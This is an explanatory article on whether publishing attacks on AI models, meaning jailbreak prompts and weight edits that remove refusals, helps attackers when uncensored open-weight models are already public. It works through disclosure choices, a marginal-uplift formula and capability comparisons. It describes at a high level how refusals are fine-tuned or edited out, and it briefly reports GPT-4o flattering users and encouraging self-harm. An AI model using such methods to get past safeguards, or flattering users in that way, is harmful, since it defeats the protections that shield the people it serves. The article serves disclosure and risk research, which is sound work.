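# Does publishing an attack on an AI model help attackers when equivalent weights are already public?

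## What does a researcher decide when publishing an attack on an AI model?

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a weapon or with breaking into someone's computer. Security researchers look for ways around these refusals, measure how often each method works, and write up the results. A description detailed enough for a colleague to check may also be detailed enough for a stranger to misuse, so the researcher has to decide what to publish, what to share privately and what to withhold. Researchers often consider that anyone can already download models that no longer refuse, free of charge. If those models are about as capable as the one under attack, publishing another attack can seem to change nothing.

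Whether that is right depends partly on where in a model the refusals sit, and on who holds the model.

### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces the text its developers want. The weights together hold everything the model can do, including its knowledge of French and chemistry and how it behaves towards users. Refusal training comes late in the process. Developers show the model examples of good replies, human raters score its attempts, and further adjustment makes high-scoring behaviour, such as declining harmful requests, more likely.

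The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a first line of defence and filters outside the model as a second. Filters are separate programs that check the user's request or the model's reply and block what looks dangerous. The word "safeguards" covers both kinds of defence.

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, repair a fault or withdraw the model. Users of a hosted model like this only send text and get text back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI has also released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b,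 which anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, at over three million a month.

People who download a model control what runs on their machines, so they can leave off any filter that came with it. Removing the refusals takes more work because they are part of the weights, but the owner can change the weights through further training (fine-tuning) or by editing them directly. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make removing them laborious.

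An attack can be a jailbreak or safeguard removal. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It doesn't change the weights, so the attacker has to use it with every request, and on a hosted model it may stop working when the developer fixes the weakness. Safeguard removal means changing the weights of a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses. One person only has to do this once, because every copy of the modified model behaves the same way. If that person uploads the modified model for others, it is called an uncensored model. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026.

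People confuse jailbreak prompts with edits to a model's weights, partly because "jailbreak" is used for both. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) calls its method a jailbreak, although it edits the weights. Jailbreak prompts also work on open-weight models, which adds to the confusion. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of these models through prompts alone, and the share of unsafe replies rose from about 11% on plain requests to about 19% under attack. However, someone who already has the weights would usually have little reason to use prompts.

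Whether a model is hosted or its weights are public matters a good deal for disclosure. The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. A researcher can do this with a hosted model because someone can fix it. When people have copies on their own machines, the developer can improve the next release but cannot fix the copies already downloaded.

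### Uplift, and compared with what

Suppose a hobbyist finds that a popular bicycle lock opens without its key, and films herself opening one. The film is a proof of concept, a working demonstration that an attack succeeds. For AI models, a proof of concept is usually code or prompts. How much does the film help thieves?

Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with something, compared with what they could do without it. Marginal uplift is the increase over a baseline of whatever is already available. Hardware shops sell bolt cutters, so the film's marginal uplift is the extra bicycles a thief can take with both cutters and film, compared with cutters alone. This might be close to nothing, even though the film would give a lot of uplift to a thief with bare hands. It might also be considerable, if the lock resists cutters or if the film reaches teenagers who would never have bought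 cutters.

For an attack on an AI model, the baseline is the tools, models and information that attackers can already get. Bengio and colleagues define an uplift study as one that compares how people do at a task with the model and with some baseline, such as the internet without AI. The result depends heavily on what the baseline includes, and people who disagree about whether a publication is dangerous are often disagreeing about what to include.

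Security specialists also distinguish between showing that an attack works and making it easy to carry out. *Understanding Exploit Maturity*, by the security company VulnCheck, explains how the common severity scale for software flaws does this. The scale has one category for flaws with no public exploit, another for flaws with a public proof of concept, and a higher one for flaws that attackers already use or that available tools make simple to attack.

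### Six things to release or hold back

A research project that attacks an AI model can produce up to six things, and the researcher can release most of them without the others.

1. The finding that a weakness exists. It often comes as an attack success rate, the share of test requests on which an attack gets a reply judged to comply. Developers, customers and regulators gain most from it, because they learn which safeguards not to lean on, while an attacker learns mainly where to look.
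2. A description of the method. People who build defences gain an idea of why the safeguard failed, and so does any attacker skilled enough to rebuild the attack from prose.
3. The code. Other researchers can check and extend the work without rebuilding it, and people who could never have rebuilt it can run it too.
4. The working prompts. Testers can try them on their own models, and anyone able to paste text into a chat window gets the whole attack.
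5. The modified weights. Researchers get a specimen to study, and anyone with suitable hardware gets a model that needs no further attack.
6. The harmful outputs. Reviewers can see that the attack produced something real, but the main beneficiary of a complete output is whoever wanted its content, and that person now needs neither the attack nor the model. An output that would itself help someone do harm, such as working malware or a usable weapon protocol, is a harmful artefact.

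The materials a researcher can release can't be ranked neatly from safe to dangerous. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) releases its models' weights but leaves out the models' replies and the text of the prompts. Releasing the weights seems sensible, since weights are only as dangerous as what the model can do, and the largest of these models has one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), which concerns models with a hidden flaw planted in them, makes the training method and detection tools public. It shares the altered weights only on request, for research, on the grounds that they are "directly usable artifacts".

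Publishing even just the finding can require care. Maple and colleagues ask whether each item only documents a weakness or also reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. They published overall results for each model and withheld prompts, templates and code. For weapons of mass harm, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the models in a test. They also withheld the prompts for a reason unrelated to attackers. Developers could train their models on published prompts and score well without making the models more robust.

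Opinions about who gains from publication differ most over the code. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), which offers guidance to researchers on language technology, recommends releasing code where appropriate. It argues that malicious hackers will always find the time to rebuild an attack, whereas defenders are short of time and need clear resources. This argument is plausible for determined attackers but much weaker for idle or unskilled ones, who may not rebuild anything. The guidance treats publishing a paper and releasing its code as separate decisions, and asks researchers who conclude that their code is too risky to release to consider whether they should still publish the paper.

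### The "already public" argument

The strongest short argument for publishing is that anyone who wants a capable model that does not refuse can already download one and run it where no company can monitor its use. Someone intent on harm will prefer that to a jailbreak of a hosted model, which might soon stop working and might get their account reported. On this argument, a published attack gives that person nothing they lack, but it shows developers and everyone who relies on safeguards that these can fail. Keeping the attack secret would withhold that knowledge without improving safety.

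The argument that publishing an attack adds little when equivalent weights are already public is a serious one, and in some cases it fits the facts closely. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) studies safeguard removal on GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model with roughly 320 billion parameters. The removal method had been available with code since 2024, and both the original weights and the uncensored version under study were free to download before the paper appeared. Developers reason similarly about releasing whole models. According to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to carry out malicious tasks as a test, concluded that it posed no greater danger than existing models, and released it. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed the release.

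But the argument contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that the capability is public, meaning that anyone can download a model that gives this kind of help at about the same quality. The second is that the technique is public, meaning that people already know this way past the safeguards. The two claims need separate evidence. To support the claim about capability, somebody has to compare what the models can do, and a count of uncensored models settles little if none of them is good enough at the task in question. To support the claim about technique, somebody has to check what earlier papers and tools contained and how much work they left to the reader.

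An attack technique can be public when the capability it unlocks is not, and the reverse is also possible. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports jailbreaks of hosted models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that framed requests in ways the literature had already described. Its author notified none of the three companies for that reason, but the age of a technique doesn't show whether the capability is also public. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading proprietary ones. People often cite this lag in support of the "already public" argument. It does support the argument for last year's hosted models, but it also suggests that the newest ones can do some things that no downloadable model can do yet.

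In the reverse case, a researcher publishes a new technique for getting help that people could already get from a downloadable model. The argument for publishing then depends entirely on the claim that attackers gain no new capability. That claim may well be strong enough, at least for the model the researcher tested, but the technique may also work on other models. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* withholds its code for this reason, even though the method, the weights and an uncensored version of the model are all public. The uncensored version is a single model, whereas the code would work on any model with the same broad design (a "mixture of experts"), presumably including more capable ones that nobody has released yet. The paper also concedes that the engineering detail it includes is of some use to an attacker.

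Public models and techniques vary in how hard they are to use. Anyone can download the largest open-weight models, but running and modifying them takes hardware and expertise that most people lack. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the risk of misuse from these models lies mostly with well-resourced actors. When Arditi and colleagues released their method in 2024, they pointed out that people already knew how to remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. They acknowledged that their method was simpler, at under $5 of computing for a model of 70 billion parameters, but judged that it lowered the barrier only marginally. *Paper2Skill* (2026) contributes no new attack, but it turns published jailbreak papers into ready-made testing modules. It acknowledges that this alone may make the attacks easier to repeat and to run in bulk.

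*Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a jailbreak of GPT-5.4, a hosted OpenAI model, and defends publication by arguing that anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack, so concealing the method would protect very little. This shows that the attack is easy for someone who knows the method, but not that people already knew it or would soon have found it themselves. The case against concealment depends on one of those being true. The researchers seem to have thought the knowledge was worth something, since they gave OpenAI the full details before they published.

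## How can the added uplift of a publication be worked out?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model. It released only the smaller versions at first because it feared people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and published their copy. They wanted to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, so holding the model back was futile.

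Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine arguments of this kind and separate the factors they depend on. They ask whether a disclosure helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps people trying to prevent the misuse. The answer depends partly on how easily an attacker could have rebuilt GPT-2, but also on quite a few other factors.

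### What attackers gain

A publication adds nothing for attackers who would have had the knowledge anyway, including those who would have discovered it independently. Anyone with a chat window and a few spare days can look for a jailbreak, but working out how to edit refusals out of a model's weights takes some understanding of how networks represent information. The added uplift therefore depends partly on who has the skill and equipment to make the discovery. If only people who would never misuse the knowledge could have found it, no attacker would have discovered it independently. But some attackers are among the most skilled people in the world, and they may be able to make even difficult discoveries themselves.

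Other attackers would have got the knowledge from someone they know, even without the publication. The more freely attackers share methods, the fewer of them need to discover an attack independently, and if they share freely enough, one discoverer is sufficient. Uncensored models are an extreme case of such sharing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts attackers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to a developer's. It gives more weight to how the tiers interact than to any single tier, because a skilled team can do the difficult part and pass the result to less skilled attackers.

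Shevlane and Dafoe leave out of the calculation the possibility that a rival team might soon publish the same finding, because they want researchers to choose the rule they would like their whole field to follow.

Attackers who would not have had the knowledge without the publication still have to understand and apply it. Many will never read the paper, or will read it and not understand it. This protection depends on the publication as well as the reader, since a clear blog post reaches people whom a dense technical paper does not. Uplift also depends on how much work remains after reading. An attacker with a working jailbreak prompt has almost nothing left to do, while one with only a description of how to remove safeguards still has a good deal to do.

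Work meant for defenders can also help attackers. Researchers built Grover, a model that writes fake news, so that others could study such text, and they also built a detector for Grover's articles. When they removed the articles the detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker with a copy of the detector could do the same, which is a reason not to give it to everyone.

### Why people of middling skill gain most

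Publication makes the most difference to attackers of intermediate ability, who can follow instructions that they could not have written. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Very capable attackers can apply almost anything in a paper but may well have known it already, while novices probably can't use what they learn from it.

The zone is wider for some kinds of knowledge than for others. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, the zone extends upwards, because even highly skilled attackers gain from reading about it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the Einstein case. In the "script kiddie" case, named after hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's programs without understanding them, the knowledge takes so little skill to apply that the zone extends down to near-beginners.

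Each thing a researcher can release helps a different group of attackers. A new insight helps strong attackers who could almost have found it themselves, code mostly helps weaker ones, and weights help people who could not have paid to train the model. A researcher who releases the code as well as the paper therefore helps an additional group of attackers.

The idea of a Goldilocks zone is plausible, but it comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and the closest estimates don't clearly show attackers of middling skill gaining most. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, with and without help from AI. They found no consistent tendency for AI to help weaker or stronger attackers more. Amateur phishing gained most from the models of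 late 2025, which seems to be a gain for script kiddies, since asking a chatbot for a persuasive email takes hardly any skill. These figures concern help from AI in general, not from publications about it, and for eight of the nine kinds of attack the estimates came from language models playing the part of experts. The figures are still a reason to check who gains from a particular publication instead of assuming that it is attackers of middling skill.

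### What defenders gain

Defenders may also have already known what a publication reveals. Shevlane and Dafoe distinguish between an insight that helps defenders build a defence and a warning that they need one. A warning is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which ones work, but worth little when there is one obvious way to misuse the technology and everybody has thought of it. No developer would now be surprised that people can fine-tune the refusals out of an open-weight model, though a measurement of how little it costs might surprise them. Defenders are also often large companies with their own research teams, so they may be more likely than attackers to have made the discovery themselves.

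If defenders learn something new from the publication, its value to them depends on how many more people then work on a solution and whether one exists. Some weaknesses are superficial, but others come from the system's basic design, and no small change will remove them. If Casper and colleagues are right that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, that weakness is of the second kind. Where no fix exists, detecting the attack may be enough, but only the model's host can look for it.

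A fix also has to reach the systems that need it. A provider can easily update a hosted model, but defenders can't update copies that attackers have already downloaded. A finding about weights already in circulation can therefore be almost useless to defenders, even if the same finding about a hosted model would help them a lot.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

This list of factors covers what a researcher should look at, but offers less guidance on how to make the comparison with what already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) focus mainly on that comparison in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They ask whether releasing a model's weights adds to the risk that society already faces from closed models and from older tools such as web search. For someone publishing an attack, open-weight models are instead part of the baseline, but the method still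 applies. It has six steps, illustrated here with a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to write scam emails.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Here it might be a fraudster with no technical training who wants emails tailored to each victim.
2. Describe the risk that exists already. Fraudsters wrote scam emails long before there were chatbots, and can now also write them with an uncensored model.
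3. Describe the existing defences. Spam filters and warnings built into email programs work on a scam whoever or whatever wrote it.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the existing risk and defences. Do emails from the jailbroken model get past the filters more often, or cost less per victim, than the emails that fraudsters can already produce?
5. Ask how easily defences could adapt. The filters might learn to recognise the new emails, perhaps with the help of the same models.
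6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis might assume, for instance, that writing the emails is what holds fraudsters back, when the difficulty is really in collecting the money.

Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to assess seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse. Only the study of AI-generated child sexual abuse material completed every step, and four studies offered no evidence on the fourth step, which the argument depends on. Hazell's 2023 study of phishing did not examine whether AI-written emails could get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation estimated how much money a language model would save propagandists on writing, but left out the cost of running the accounts that spread the material, which is probably larger. Gopal and colleagues studied whether open models could help people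 obtain pandemic viruses, but did not compare that help with what is already on the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues say only that, because of these gaps, the studies can't by themselves establish that open models added to the danger. The studies could still be right about the danger itself. The distinction matters when people cite the lack of evidence for marginal risk as a reason to publish, because most of the studies had not looked for that evidence.

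Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged that open models added considerably to the risk of faked sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, non-experts could then use it easily, and many such models ran on a phone. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the added risk low, because attackers had had search tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too.

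Their judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, and AI has changed a great deal since then. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, cite a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. They also cite tests on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps. No model from before 2026 completed the attack, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in six out of ten attempts. An assessment of marginal risk therefore needs a date, because both the baseline and what is compared with it keep changing.

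According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with a baseline. Developers also disagree on which baseline to use. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous cyber capability compares the model with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's doesn't specify a comparison. The choice matters because almost any jailbreak of a capable model would look serious compared with a world without generative AI, but might look trivial compared with the best uncensored model.

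### A formula for added uplift

People who model risk often multiply factors like these. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Anterola and colleagues do something similar for each kind of attack, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and add up the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) compares the risk after a developer deploys a model with the risk if the developer had never deployed it. It estimates how much safeguards help from the time users would need to find a way past them. A published jailbreak would shorten that time.

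The formula below applies the same approach to publishing an attack. It is this reference's own illustration, and none of the works named here uses it.

Added uplift = the sum, over all groups of attackers, of N × (a1 − a0) × (v − b)

N is the number of people in a group who would misuse the model if they could. The chance that one of them has a usable technique is a0 before publication and a1 afterwards. Independent discovery and sharing among attackers raise a0, and how far a1 exceeds a0 depends on how well people in the group can understand and apply what they read. The unlocked model's value to them is v, and b is the value of the best alternative that is already public, such as an uncensored model. If b is larger than v, the difference v − b counts as zero, because someone who has a better tool will keep using it.

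The two brackets correspond to the two claims in the "already public" argument. If the technique is already public, a1 equals a0. If the capability is already public, b is at least as large as v. Either claim alone reduces a group's added uplift to zero, but only if it is entirely true. If it is only mostly true, some uplift remains and is multiplied by N, which may be large.

Suppose a thousand people want to misuse a hosted model, and a researcher publishes a jailbreak for it. All the numbers here are invented.

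| Group | People (N) | Chance before (a0) | Chance after (a1) | Extra people with the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Middling skill | 180 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 72 |
| Novices | 800 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 16 |
| Total | 1,000 | | | 89 |

Most of the experts already had a technique, so publication helps only one of them. Novices are by far the largest group, but few of them can use what they read. People of middling skill account for four-fifths of the increase, although they are less than a fifth of the thousand people.

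The added uplift from these 89 people depends on what else they could have used. If v is 1 and an uncensored model is just as good as the unlocked one, b is also 1 and the added uplift is 0, however many people learn the technique. If the uncensored model is nine-tenths as good, the added uplift is 89 × 0.1, or 8.9. If it is half as good, the added uplift is 44.5. One unit is one person going from no help to the full help of the unlocked model, so 8.9 means the publication helps attackers about as much as giving the unlocked model to nine people who previously had nothing.

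The added uplift also depends on the form of the publication. Suppose the researcher includes prompts ready to paste, so that the novices' chance of having a usable technique rises to 0.30 instead of 0.03, and nothing changes for the other two groups. Then 305 extra people have the technique, 232 of them novices. With b at 0.9, the added uplift rises from 8.9 to 30.5, even though the model and the public alternative are the same as before.

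### Equivalent for whom?

The calculation so far assumes that the public alternative is equally good for everybody, which is unlikely. Suppose that b is 1 for experts and novices but only 0.7 for people of middling skill. This might happen because experts can run the largest open-weight model and make up for its faults, while novices ask for simple things that any recent model does well. People in between want help with harder work but can't run or adapt the largest open-weight models, so they use smaller ones. The experts and novices then contribute nothing to the total, and the middling group contributes 72 × 0.3 = 21.6.

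A researcher could easily miss this. Researchers are experts, and one who tries the uncensored model at work, on good hardware, might find it as useful as the hosted one and conclude that publication adds nothing. That is correct for experts but not for everyone. Averaging also hides the shortfall. The average value of b across all thousand people is 0.946, which is close to equivalence, and using it for everyone gives an added uplift of about 4.8, less than a quarter of the true figure, because the shortfall is concentrated in the group that learns most from the publication. Public weights have to be equivalent for each kind of attacker before the "already public" argument can bring the total to zero. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that people discussing independent discovery tend to cite the most capable wrongdoers, such as states, who would have found the knowledge anyway, and forget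 the many others who would not.

Testing equivalence group by group requires defining the groups, and AI developers are often vague about this. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, compared how twelve developers' safety policies describe the attackers they worry about. The start-up Magic was unusually specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang proposes describing attackers by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This seems a clear improvement on a single scale of ability like the one in the example. A trained chemist who can't program and a programmer who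 knows no chemistry might both count as middling on such a scale, but they would want different things from a model and have different alternatives.

Real values for the formula would be hard to find. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates about an attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage done, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because probabilities can't go above 1. N is a quantity, so it is probably less certain than a0 and a1. Anterola and colleagues estimate the world's losses from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They set most of their other values by their own judgement, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose a threshold.

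An answer of 21.6 would therefore be unreliable as a forecast. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption a conclusion depends on. Someone who says that a publication adds nothing must believe that, for every group, either a1 equals a0 or b is at least v, and can say which holds and give the evidence.

### What has to be set against the total

The formula counts only what attackers gain, but in one simple case the defensive benefit can be measured in the same units. Before publication, 62 of the thousand people have a usable technique: 18 experts, 36 people of middling skill and 8 novices. Afterwards, 151 have one. If the publication leads the developer to fix the weakness, all 151 lose the technique, including the 62 who would otherwise have kept using it.

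Suppose the weakness would have lasted another year without publication. The 62 people would have had 744 person-months of use in total. With publication, 151 people have the technique until the developer fixes the weakness, and they reach 744 person-months after about five months. So if public alternatives are equally good for all three groups, publication leaves attackers worse off when the fix takes less than about five months, and better off when it takes longer. If the attack is on downloaded weights, the extra use continues indefinitely because no fix arrives.

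This may overstate the benefit of publication, because a private message to the developer might have brought the same fix without giving the technique to another 89 people. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing all the ways to disclose, not just publication with silence. The benefit of publication itself is whatever a private message would not have achieved, such as putting pressure on a slow developer or alerting other companies whose models have the same weakness.

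The "already public" argument also reduces the benefit of fixing the jailbreak. If uncensored models are fully equivalent for everybody, attackers who lose the jailbreak switch to one of those models and are no worse off. A researcher who says that publication can't help attackers because equivalent weights are public therefore can't also say that the resulting fix will stop them. The researcher has to justify publication by other benefits, such as what customers and developers learn about the safeguards that failed. Those lessons may help developers protect a later model that has no public equivalent.

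These other benefits are much harder to express as a number of attackers. They go to different people, often years later, and only if somebody acts on the publication. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps give no way to weigh benefits against marginal risk. Shevlane and Dafoe count benefits to security but leave out others, such as scientific progress, and say that a publication that is bad for security might still be worth it overall.

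Biologists ran into the same difficulty with gain-of-function research, which studies viruses by altering them in ways that can make them more dangerous. Casagrande, Meyer and Berger (2015) assessed this research for the US government's biosecurity advisers in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. They divided the work into three tasks with different methods, assessing the risk of accidents quantitatively, the risk of deliberate misuse only partly quantitatively, and the benefits separately from both. But the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff pointed out at a National Academies workshop that the expected benefits were themselves reductions in risk, so the same methods should apply to them.

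Fischhoff's point also applies to the defensive benefits of publishing an attack, and one way to act on it is to count the 62 people who lose the jailbreak. Evidence of those benefits is still hard to get, though. A researcher can test on the day of publication whether an attack works, but the benefit is misuse that never happens, and it depends on what developers do after reading the paper.

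## When do public weights count as equivalent?

Whether equivalent weights are already public depends on the attackers, the task and the date. Four things must be true for public weights to count as equivalent.

1. The downloadable model is as good as the hosted one at the dangerous task itself, whatever their average scores on other tasks.
2. It no longer refuses that task, and it lost no ability when somebody removed its safeguards.
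3. The attackers in question can afford the hardware to run it.
4. They can download it on the day the researcher publishes.

If the public model does not meet all of these conditions for a group of attackers, b in the formula for added uplift is lower for that group.

### Ability at the dangerous task

An open-weight model can be about as useful as a hosted one for answering science questions but much less useful for attacking a browser. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with hosted American models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 92.9%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into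 a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview scored 57.2%.

Even a score on the right subject can mislead if it includes credit for partial progress. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same benchmark, ExploitBench. It scored 32%, but ExploitBench gives credit for early stages such as making the program crash, while an attacker usually wants to reach the last stage, running code of their choice on the target. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached that stage in none of the 41 tasks, while the best hosted models reached it in 20 on average. An expert might be able to turn Kimi K3's partial results into a working exploit, but most other people could not.

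CAISI turned off the hosted models' external filters for its capability tests. This makes the results relevant to marginal uplift, because a jailbreak's value to an attacker depends on what the hosted model can do without its safeguards. But CAISI didn't test any model with its trained-in refusals removed, so its scores can't show whether an uncensored GLM-5.2 is as capable as the original.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

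Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested a version it had trained to stop refusing unsafe requests and to be as capable as possible at dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers had been judging the risk of open-weight releases by how often the model refused such requests. That tests only the released version, which a determined attacker will change.

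The study assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but could do a lot of further training on it.

For biology, the researchers compared the altered model with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. They used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get by jailbreaking it. On OpenAI's four main biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three.

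The model was generally the best of the open models, though usually by a small margin. It was level with Kimi K2 on practical laboratory knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding mistakes in experimental protocols, and within the margin of error of all three other open models on long written answers about biological threats. It was clearly ahead on a new test that used protocols not available online. In further tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols.

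The cybersecurity training had little effect. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 overall. On five simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, which the extra security training did not fix. They compared gpt-oss only with o3 on these tests, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than other open-weight models.

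Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add only a small marginal risk. The altered model was less capable than o3 overall, and on most of the biology tests another open-weight model already scored about as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. Wallace and colleagues also cautioned that a series of releases, each adding little risk, could together reach a dangerous level, so developers should consider absolute risk as well.

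The researchers admit that they did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss. An attacker could therefore have got higher scores from the rivals, so the comparison overstates gpt-oss's lead and its marginal risk. A fairer comparison would probably have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on fairly little data with simple tools, and a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of it. This biases the results in the other direction, but the effect seems smaller because the rivals had no such training at all.

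If a public model does worse than a hosted one as downloaded, further training might close the difference, but only for attackers who can do that training. The lower score is therefore good evidence that the models aren't equivalent for a novice, but much weaker evidence that they aren't equivalent for a state.

OpenAI released the ordinary gpt-oss weights but withheld the versions it had trained to be harmful. It published the results and a general account of the training because it judged that the value of openness about the process outweighed the little help that high-level details would give an attacker. The altered weights would have saved an attacker the expertise and the million dollars needed to train them.

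### The safety gap

Refusals can hide much of what a model can do. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss as released scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give any, but it scored above the human expert baseline after the malicious fine-tuning. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general way to measure this difference. It estimates a model's "effective dangerous capabilities", meaning its capacity to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests, before and after removing its safeguards. The safety gap is the estimate after removal minus the estimate before.

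A direct measurement would need realistic dangerous requests with expert answers to mark against. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such collection, and publishing one would be dangerous in itself. They measure two simpler things and multiply them:

Effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the model answers correctly. The questions are harmless, but people who do well on them tend to have knowledge that could also be used for harm. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing.

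Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on Meta's Llama 3 models. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model, with one billion parameters, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, but it raised compliance from typically below 5% to as high as 95%. If compliance went from 5% to 95% at every size, the largest model's score (accuracy times compliance) would rise from about 0.04 to 0.81, a safety gap of 0.77. The smallest model's score would rise from about 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.5. The gap widens with size because larger models are more accurate. Testing only the released versions would miss this, because refusals keep nearly all of their scores below 0.05 whatever their size.

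The study also suggests that removing safeguards can make a model less capable, depending on the method. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed the safeguards by fine-tuning, the quality of the models' replies to ordinary trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, though less in larger models. When they edited the weights directly, quality stayed about the same. Multiple-choice scores did not reveal the damage from fine-tuning. A researcher who claims equivalence should therefore test the uncensored version that attackers would actually download, on tasks that require written answers.

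Multiplying the two scores gives too high a result if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones on the same subject. The study also covers only Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, both now old. The safety gap compares an open-weight model with its own uncensored version, so even a large gap doesn't establish equivalence with a hosted model. The uncensored model's score has to match the hosted model's score after a jailbreak.

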